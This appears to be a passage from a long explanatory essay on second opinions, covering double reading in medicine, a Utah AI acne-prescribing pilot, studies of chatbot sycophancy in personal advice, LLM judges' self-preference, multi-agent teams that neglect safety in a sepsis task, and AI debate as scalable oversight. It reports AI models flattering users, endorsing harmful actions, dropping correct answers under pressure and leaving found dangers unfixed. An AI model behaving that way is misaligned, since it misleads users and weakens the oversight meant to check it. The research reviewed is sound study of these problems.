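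In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (2016), Elmore and colleagues found a larger effect for breast tissue samples. They used diagnoses that 115 pathologists had made separately to simulate having a second pathologist read every sample and a third break ties. The share of wrong classifications fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. Almost three-quarters of the errors remained, probably because pathologists find the same samples difficult.

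These gains depend on the second reader forming an independent opinion. In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2015), Klompenhouwer and colleagues found that pairs of readers in a Dutch screening programme detected a larger share of cancers when the second reader did not know the first reader's decision. These pairs also called back more women who turned out to be healthy.

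Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. If the second reader instead sees the first reader's "normal" and half the time accepts that result without looking properly, together they miss 12% (0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)), three times as many, for nearly the same cost.

An AI assistant that has read the doctor's hunch is giving a second opinion after seeing the first, and so is a doctor who approves an AI's recommendation. A simple remedy in the first case is to give the assistant the symptoms but not the diagnosis. In the second, the doctor can write down an answer before looking at the AI's. Whether another AI can give the second opinion is a separate question.

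### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI then recommends a treatment, and the patient checks in every week. Patients who don't improve go to a human clinician.

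ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For about the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

The state describes a stricter plan. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules a patient out. In the third stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Two doctors who decide separately would catch more errors than a single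 doctor who signs off on a recommendation.

The AI has little room for sycophancy because it can only choose from a list of approved treatments, using photographs and structured answers. The list includes creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, but no pills, and a patient cannot argue the AI into prescribing something stronger. She can still slant her answers to get the cream she wants, but that would also mislead a human doctor working from the same form.

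### What each stage would catch

A physician's review before sending can catch a wrong cream, a misread photograph or a missed exclusion before it does harm. It cannot reveal a fact that isn't on the form, such as a pregnancy the patient doesn't know about. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also rely on it too much, an effect Dratsch measured.

A hundred patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, the first 100 have only a 10% chance of including one. The first 600 have a 45% chance, and reviewers would still have to spot it. The rule about hard stops has a similar weakness, because only some applicants have one. Suppose 300 people apply and 30 of them should be excluded. An AI that misses one in 20 such people would still have a 21% chance of catching all 30.

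Daily review afterwards would catch the same visible errors, but some patients would already have used the cream. For acne, that may be a reasonable trade-off, because a patient can usually stop using the wrong cream and irritated skin tends to recover. Daily review would also show patterns that are hard to see in a single case, such as a tendency to mistake rosacea, another cause of facial redness, for acne.

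Sampling protects very few individual patients. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and two are wrong, a 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one error. Over six months that rises to 72%, but by then a dozen patients have had the wrong treatment. A sample is better at showing that the error rate has risen, for instance after a software update. The state also requires immediate review of any reported harm, so at this stage patients do most of the checking.

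Agreement rates are a weak measure throughout, because a reviewer who defers to the AI raises them just as a better AI would. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. In an older Utah pilot, where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, physicians first agreed with the AI in 91% of cases. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% after a second review. The second reviewers may have corrected colleagues who were too strict, or they may have given the AI the benefit of the doubt.

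Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) adds that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewals that patients requested from January to September. If the agreement figures cover only requests the AI completed, they come from the easier cases.

Nolla could learn more from its first 100 patients by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. It could also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as the *BMJ* did with its peer reviewers. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether doctors often agree with the AI because it is good or because they are tired.

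### The case for the design

Some of Nolla's patients would otherwise get no treatment, so it is not always fair to compare Nolla with a careful dermatologist. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, argues that dermatologists who see less ordinary acne will have more time for melanoma. But a dermatologist who examines someone for acne may notice a suspicious mole, and an AI that looks only at photographs of the face will miss one on the patient's back.

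Utah has also kept the late checks in place. Every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or cover the risk itself. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. These rules give the company and its physicians something to lose. The threat of a lawsuit is weak for acne, because few lawyers would take a case over a rash, though a rash is also a small harm. A severe adverse event would return the whole pilot to human review.

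The reviewers are a weaker point. Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, also advises the company, so he has a stake in its success. The state plans to have outside auditors examine the AI's decisions with patients' names removed. This would help most if the auditors choose the cases and answer to the state, as the back-checkers in Gujarat answered to people who wanted accurate readings.

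The renewal pilot did attract something like an opponent. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had approved the pilot without consulting the board, and argued that every refill needs a new clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) noted that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more blood pressure tablets.

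The board now has a working group that comments on proposals before approval, and KSL reports that board members helped develop the acne pilot. The board can challenge the rules that govern all prescriptions before any patient is at risk. This takes far less work than arguing against each prescription, which the board cannot do.

Fadul hopes to extend AI prescribing to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in using it to treat urinary infections and influenza. The acne results would provide little evidence about whether the same supervision is enough for those infections. A missed kidney infection can become dangerous within days, so a weekly sample could catch the mistake only after the patient is in hospital.

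## Personal and financial decisions made with a chatbot

A pharmacist usually checks a patient's new prescription, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to cut off her brother or sell her shares often has nobody to check the answer. Neither her brother nor the buyer of the shares sees the conversation.

According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of users in a large sample from March and April 2026 wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Relationships made up 12% of these conversations and personal finance 11%. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of all these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A common fault was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

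People often act on a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, though it did not improve their well-being. The share was 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

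Whether sycophancy makes these decisions worse is disputed. The two largest bodies of evidence point in different directions.

### Quarrels told from one side

The case for harm rests mainly on a study in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Some test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask readers who was at fault. The researchers chose 2,000 disputes in which readers had sided against the writer, and the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of them on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature.

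Cheng and colleagues report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, which is a wider gap than a 49% relative increase. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a chart in which the 11 models range from 38 to 55 points above that, so a typical model endorsed nearly nine actions in ten.

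One user asked whether it was wrong to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the user's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that the lack of bins was unfortunate.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves 43% to 62% more "in the right" and were 21% to 28% less willing to apologize or make amends. In a third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant. The effects were smaller, with users of the sycophantic version feeling 25% more in the right and 10%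 less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

Two simple remedies failed to reduce the AI's influence. Replies in a neutral, machine-like tone influenced participants as much as warm ones. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it changed their judgment of the quarrel just as much.

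The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A brother who could read the conversation would supply that point of view, but without him the chatbot repeats the user's own account to her in more confident language.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the sycophantic assistant only with one that disapproved of what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They also had no control group that skipped the conversation. In the live chats, willingness to make amends differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but the experiment cannot show whether the sycophantic assistant lowered it or the critical one raised it.

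We also can't tell who was right in the live chats, because nobody heard from the other person in the conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version with the same title, say they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Some participants who became less willing to apologize may have done little wrong.

### Choices made after a chat

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or choosing how much to give a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then decided at once, without talking to anyone, while others first chatted for about three minutes with an assistant running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The assistant was either an ordinary version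 or one with an added instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If users had accepted its arguments without allowing for this bias, people leaning in opposite directions should have ended up farther apart.

Chatting with a chatbot brought the choices of people leaning toward a higher number and those leaning toward a lower one closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a unit based on how much people's choices normally vary). A chat lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 and raised the second group's by 0.103, shrinking the gap by about 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, how much people would pay for coffee, showed even weak statistical evidence of a wider gap,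 and chance alone would produce one or two such results.

In one game, for example, three players each had $3 and secretly chose how much to put into a shared fund. The organizers multiplied the total by 1.2 and split it equally. One participant leaned toward giving little. The ordinary assistant calculated that he would get back only 40 cents of each dollar he put in, but added that the group would gain, and suggested a moderate amount. He gave $1.61. Another participant, who also leaned toward giving little, used the more agreeable version. It called her distrust of other players "a valuable guide", and she gave nothing.

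On average, the gap was almost exactly the same size after a chat with the more agreeable version as it would have been without a chat. The extra sycophancy therefore influenced people, but only enough to cancel the benefit of the conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push choices apart. The experts had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them expect more harm. To compare the results with these predictions, Conlon and Schwardmann also used a different measure for yes-or-no choices, which reduces the convergence to 0.13 standard deviations.

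Convergence is not always an improvement. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after an ordinary chat, so the advice helped. But most of the tasks had no correct answer. A cautious saver and a bold one should make different investments, and an assistant that steers both toward moderate ones could leave each with a worse portfolio. Participants felt more confident that they had chosen well for themselves, but they felt even more confident after talking to the more agreeable version, so their confidence is poor evidence of a good choice.

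### How users might discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery from a chatbot and correct for it. In a simplified example of how this could work, two people are deciding what percentage of their savings to put into shares. Anna starts at 70 and Ben at 30. The assistant's information points to 50, but it shifts its advice 10 points toward each user's leaning, so it recommends 60 to Anna and 40 to Ben. Both know that it flatters by about 10 points and correct the advice back to 50. If each then moves halfway from their starting point to 50, they end at 60 and 40, which halves the gap between them.

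Now suppose the assistant flatters by 30 points while Anna and Ben still expect 10. It recommends 80 and 20, they correct this to 70 and 30, and neither moves. This is roughly what happened with the more agreeable version. If they expected no flattery, the ordinary assistant's advice would take them to 65 and 35, still closer together than they began.

Let *G* be the initial gap between two people, *w* the weight they give the advice, *s* the amount of flattery and *e* the amount they expect. The gap afterwards is (1 − *w*)*G* + 2*w*(*s* − *e*). The assistant widens the gap only when the unexpected flattery, *s* − *e*, is more than half of *G*. Anna and Ben would need more than 20 points of unexpected flattery, while two people who start at 52 and 48 would need more than 2. People who are nearly undecided, like the participants whom Cheng and colleagues asked about ambiguous quarrels, may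 therefore be the easiest to divide.

This is the same reasoning as in Milgrom and Roberts's model, where a wary judge learns the truth from a biased party by allowing for the bias. If users allow for a chatbot's bias in the same way, they have less need for an opponent.

A comparison of regular and less frequent users offers some support for this account. The gap narrowed by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by only 0.10 among those who used it less often, which is consistent with the less frequent users not having learned how much chatbots flatter. But regular users also found the conversations more useful, so the gap may have narrowed more for them because they gave the advice more weight. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test their explanation directly.

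The *Science* study gives reasons to doubt that users will correct for a chatbot's flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected. This fits the idea that users who don't suspect flattery fail to correct for it, but it also suggests that many users don't suspect it. Labelling the adviser as an AI did not weaken its influence, though it should have if people expected more flattery from an AI than from a person.

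A user who suspects that a chatbot is giving her one-sided evidence can lower her confidence, but she cannot work out which missing fact would have corrected her. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about number sequences. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "rising even numbers". An assistant that offers 8, 10, 12 confirms her guess, while 3, 7, 20 would show that it is wrong. Users of an ordinary GPT chatbot grew 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds.

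### Why the results differ

The comparison group explains part of the disagreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several points of view. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests some of the effect in the *Science* study came from the critical assistant making people more apologetic. However, blame and willingness to apologize are different outcomes, so both results could be right.

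The studies also measured different things. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of an assistant. The version did not detectably affect how often people changed their opinions. But the "objective" version, instructed to put accuracy before agreement, was more likely than the ordinary one to lower their confidence. With only about 50 people using each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions.

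| Study | Sycophantic or ordinary assistant compared with | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | A critical assistant | Willingness to make amends | 10% lower |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one chat | A neutral assistant | Blame for the other person | No increase |
| Naveed and Fain | Other versions, including an objective one | Changes of opinion | No clear difference |
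| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices | Opposite sides 0.22 closer |

A single experiment can also find an effect on confidence but not on choices. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their more agreeable assistant widened the gap in how strongly the two groups believed in their original leanings by about 0.12 standard deviations, but did not widen the gap in their choices. If they had measured only beliefs, they would have reported that extra sycophancy divides people. A belief that changes no choice in a three-minute task could still matter later, for example when the user talks to a family member.

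The topic probably matters most to how well the assistant can argue an opponent's side. In the economic tasks, the user has read the whole problem and can pass it on. No absent person holds a missing fact, so the assistant can raise a good counterargument from general knowledge. In a quarrel between the user and a brother, the brother may know that he apologized last week, or that the user started the argument. The assistant cannot mention this if the user leaves it out. Politics and religion could also differ from investment choices because changing one's mind about them may feel like betraying a group.

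Some of the 30 tasks involved moral choices, such as sharing money with a stranger. In those tasks the gap narrowed by only 0.07 standard deviations, an estimate too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a large narrowing. A stranger also has no shared history with the user, so even these tasks provide little evidence about families.

In a trade, the other side often gains from the user's mistake. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a buyer that a $300,000 flat is worth $320,000. The seller would not correct her even if he could read the conversation. Her mortgage lender might, since it could lose money if she stopped paying and the flat sold for less than the loan. The other party's absence therefore harms her less than it harms someone in a quarrel, provided that someone else with money at risk checks the price.

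None of these experiments involved large stakes. The economic tasks mostly paid a few dollars, and the quarrels were minor. When more is at stake, people may think harder, or they may want reassurance more. Krafton's chief executive had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and kept using ChatGPT after it gave him an unwelcome answer, but one case is not enough to tell which reaction is more common.

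Most of the experiments lasted a single sitting, but Ibrahim and colleagues also had people discuss personal problems with an assistant 12 times over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social life than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 592 participants, those who had just talked to the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough. They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. If this discourages them from talking to those people, a sycophantic assistant removes a cooperative check as well as giving poor advice.

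### An experiment that could decide

A better test would recruit both people in a real dispute, such as two flatmates who disagree about a bill. Each would describe the dispute separately and state what they thought was fair. The researchers would assign each pair at random to an ordinary assistant, a neutral one, a more sycophantic one or no assistant at all. A few weeks later, they would record who apologized, who paid and whether the flatmates still lived together.

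An experienced mediator would hear both sides, without knowing which assistant the flatmates had used, and judge what a fair outcome looked like. Reconciliation alone would not show that the outcome was fair, because an assistant could also bring the two closer by persuading the wronged flatmate to apologize. The same people would also make an investment choice, so that the researchers could compare topics within one group.

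To test the discounting account, the researchers would ask each participant beforehand what the assistant would probably tell someone with the opposite view. Participants who expect it to side with whoever is asking understand that it flatters. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right, pairs of flatmates who both understand this should end up closer together after using the ordinary assistant than pairs who used no assistant. If the ordinary assistant leaves pairs further apart even when both expect flattery, knowing about sycophancy does not protect people in quarrels.

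Such a study would need roughly 1,600 people, or 800 pairs, because it would have four groups, and detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups usually takes about 400 people in each. Flatmates' answers are not independent of each other, which could change the total.

### Where the concern remains

Current evidence suggests that sycophancy does not make ordinary choices worse on average. People who ask an assistant about a tax estimate or a savings plan get some useful information along with the flattery, and they appear to use it. Having no one to argue the other side matters less for these choices than most experts expected.

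An average can still hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose advice saves 95 users $20 each and costs five others $1,000 each. Most users benefit, but the group loses $3,100 in total. An experiment with $3 bonuses would not detect losses of that size.

Quarrels are a stronger reason for concern, because the other person has the facts the assistant is missing and assistants are more sycophantic about relationships. In the Anthropic sample, 25% of relationship conversations were sycophantic, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. Relationships therefore made up about a third of the sycophantic conversations, though they were only 12% of the total. Newer models may do better. Anthropic tested two models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus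 4.6.

People who rarely use AI may also need more protection, because they are the users least likely to know how much weight to give a chatbot's agreement. However, even they moved slightly closer together in the economic tasks.

The discounting account also implies that a sudden increase in flattery is more dangerous than a high but familiar level. Developers don't seem to be raising the level steadily. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no upward trend since 2024, and their participants liked the extra-agreeable version slightly less than the ordinary one. But an update can change a model overnight, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Users who had learned to discount the old version's flattery would have had no warning that they needed to discount more.

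## Artificial opponents: devil's advocates, second models and AI debate

A user without an opponent can try to create one. The landlord from the earlier example could tell the assistant that its letter is wrong and see whether it changes its answer. He could also use a model trained to be less agreeable, show the letter to a second model, have two models argue opposite sides, or ask a friend to play the tenant. Each option gives him less control over the criticism than the one before. None of them can produce the tenant's photographs, but each might catch a weakness that is visible in the letter itself.

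### Challenging the assistant

The easiest check is to ask the assistant whether it is sure. This helps only if the assistant changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, came from real guests. Jittham then either asked the model to reconsider or told it that it was wrong, regardless of its answer.

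Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of the answers, depending on the model. Flatly contradicting the model changed between 15.5% and 34%, and about three-quarters of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Both kinds of challenge made every model less accurate. A user who contradicts the assistant and sees it back down may think he has caught an error, but the original answer was probably right.

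The size of the harm is uncertain. Jittham reports that contradiction lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the answer changes reported in the same paper should have lowered it by about 13 points. Spotting fake reviews is also hard. The models' first answers were right only about 60% of the time, so there was little reason to keep them when contradicted. The models might change their answers less often on well-known facts.

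Users also tend to challenge answers they dislike, even when those answers are correct. The landlord has no reason to question a letter he likes, but he may well question advice to return the deposit. Suppose an assistant correctly tells 50 landlords to return the money. If 40 object and the assistant gives in to a quarter of them, ten landlords end up with worse advice. Landlords who liked the bad advice they received would not object, so the assistant would not correct it.

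### Making the model less agreeable

Developers can train a model to keep its answer when a user disagrees, but the training may also make it ignore good reasons to change its answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two effects separately. In one test, the model had answered correctly and the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and received a reference note supporting the right answer. A good model keeps its answer in the first test and changes it in the second.

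The researchers tested four small open models on four sets of questions. Before any extra training, three of the models gave up between half and three-quarters of their correct answers under pressure, while Qwen3-8B gave up only 17%. All four corrected 54% to 64% of their mistakes after seeing the note. They corrected fewer when the user presented the same note as his own opinion, so they did not believe whatever the user told them.

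Ma and colleagues then trained the models on examples that rewarded resistance to pressure. Qwen3-8B became more likely to give in. The other three became firmer, but in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set they also became worse at using evidence in at least one of its two forms. In the worst case, a Llama model answering fact-checking questions gave in 33 points less often but corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. The same model improved in both respects on questions about obscure facts, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Training for both goals at once still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

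One likely reason is that giving in to pressure and responding to evidence involve many of the same parts of a model. Ma and colleagues found this substantial overlap when they traced which parts of each model contributed to a changed answer.

Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how users object. Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Before training, it gives up half of its right answers when users object without evidence, and corrects 60% of its wrong ones when users show it evidence. Training lowers both rates to 20%. If users object to every answer, with evidence only against the wrong ones, the assistant ends with 53 right answers before training and 62 after. If users object only when they have evidence, it ends with 88 before training and 76 after.

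Large commercial models may separate the two behaviours better than these small ones. A low sycophancy score cannot show that they do, because a model that never changes its mind would get the lowest possible score.

### A second model as critic

A second model has no earlier answer to defend. If the landlord pastes in the letter without saying whose side he is on, his preference is also less likely to sway the model's answer. But the second model may share the first model's blind spots, and making it a more skilled critic does not remove them.

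Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight showed this bias. Earlier studies often could not distinguish bias from a justified preference for a better answer, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). Comparing how different judges ranked the same answer avoids that problem.

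Telling the models who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so they do not seem to have been favouring their own name. A model may rate its own answers highly because it judges them using the same assumptions that produced them. If so, hiding who wrote an answer will not make the model a good critic of its own work.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither. Related models may also favour each other. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), judges built on Qwen favoured other Qwen-based models in nine of 12 comparisons. A critic from a different developer is therefore a safer choice than another version of the same assistant.

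Having several models check each other does not necessarily make the result safer. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It was impossible to do both, and the researchers wanted to see which goal the models would sacrifice. They compared a model working alone with a team of nine copies, one managing the project and eight writing parts of the program.

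The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single models' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 5 points or less with the two least capable.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the coders check each other's work, having separate reviewers approve it, and having the manager approve it. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to test the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not work either.

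Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, worked better, though not with every model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and those that noticed a danger often left it to another agent. Eighty-four percent of the gap between teams and single models was explained by whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted less well in a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to choose between popular and accurate articles.

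These agents were balancing safety against cost, not flattering a user, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about sycophancy. But it shows that a competent critic with access to the work can still fail to fix its problems, so someone also has to be responsible for the result.

### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more formal contest in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

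In AI debate, two equally capable models take turns making short statements, each defending a different answer to a question and attacking the other's. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, then picks the winner. In training, developers reward a model only for winning, so it gains by exposing its opponent's mistakes. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

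A simple example shows how debate could help a weak judge. Suppose two models disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of the numbers. The first model's answer is 52,310 and the second's is 52,300. The first model then gives separate totals for the first 500 numbers and the last 500. If its answer is wrong, at least one of those totals must be wrong too. The second model picks a wrong total, and the first splits that half again. After about ten rounds, the disagreement is about a single number, which the judge can check.

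Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, debate could settle far harder questions than the judge could verify alone. In their small test with handwritten digits, a judge that saw six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two competing programs chose them.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters argued about a question on a story that they could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help.

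Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Debate did better than consultancy when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant the right or wrong answer. However, when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than on their own.

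*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of an assistant resembles consultancy, because a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But nobody tells an ordinary assistant to defend a wrong answer half the time, so comparisons of debate with consultancy may exaggerate the benefit of debate. These comparisons are more apt when the assistant is sycophantic and the user is wrong, because the assistant is then arguing for the wrong side.

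### When debate beats a single adviser

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a fairer version of the single adviser. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its own solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the debate version, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judge decided. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong model and weak judge, and made no clear difference in the other two.

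The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings that failed, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge also became less careful. Without a critic, one judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, because it often just summarized what the critic said. Justice LaSalle relied on opposing lawyers in a similar way.

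A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser that also argued for its own solution did not close the gap, so the gain did not come just from using more AI. A user could get most of the value of a debate by asking one independent critic. However, the evidence is limited to five pairings, which are too few to establish when this works, and to code and puzzles, which have answers a judge can test.

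Debate can also help people correct their beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Others questioned a single adviser assigned either the true statement or the false one. The table shows how often the judges were right.

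| Judge | Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human result is encouraging but modest. People who read a debate began with accuracy below 50%, so guessing alone would have improved their score. They finished about 9 points above those who questioned a single adviser, but each group had fewer than 100 people, so the difference could be chance. Combining several people's votes after the debate, with more weight for confident voters, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

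Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved after the debate, but the small Gemma model fell from well above chance to no better than guessing. An automated debate could therefore be worse than no debate if the judge is too weak.

Panels of AI judges also did better when they contained different models. Carro and colleagues told some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one, then let them discuss the debate. In seven-judge panels made up of one model, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

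### How debate can mislead

Even an honest debate can leave the judge with the wrong impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate may verify the right claim while steering how the judge interprets it. If a drug raises the yearly risk of a blood clot from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a debater can truthfully say that it doubles the risk. The judge may then make a poor choice unless the other debater explains how small the risk is.

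A dishonest debater may also hide a mistake in a long argument. The dispute about the sum ends quickly because the second model can always find a wrong total. But in scientific or legal disputes, both debaters may know that a complicated argument is wrong without being able to say which step fails. Theorists have proposed new debate rules to limit this problem, but the experiments described here did not test them.

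For the landlord, missing facts are the bigger problem. If he sets up a debate, both models will work from his account of the damage. The argument for the tenant might usefully remind him to check whether anybody photographed the flat, but it cannot supply the photographs. Advocates appointed by the surveillance court have the same problem when they see only the government's application. Khan's debaters had an advantage over these models because they had read the story and the judge had not.

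The landlord would also have a stake in the debate he is judging, because he keeps the deposit if he sides with the model that argues for him. The people in Carro's experiment had nothing to gain from either answer.

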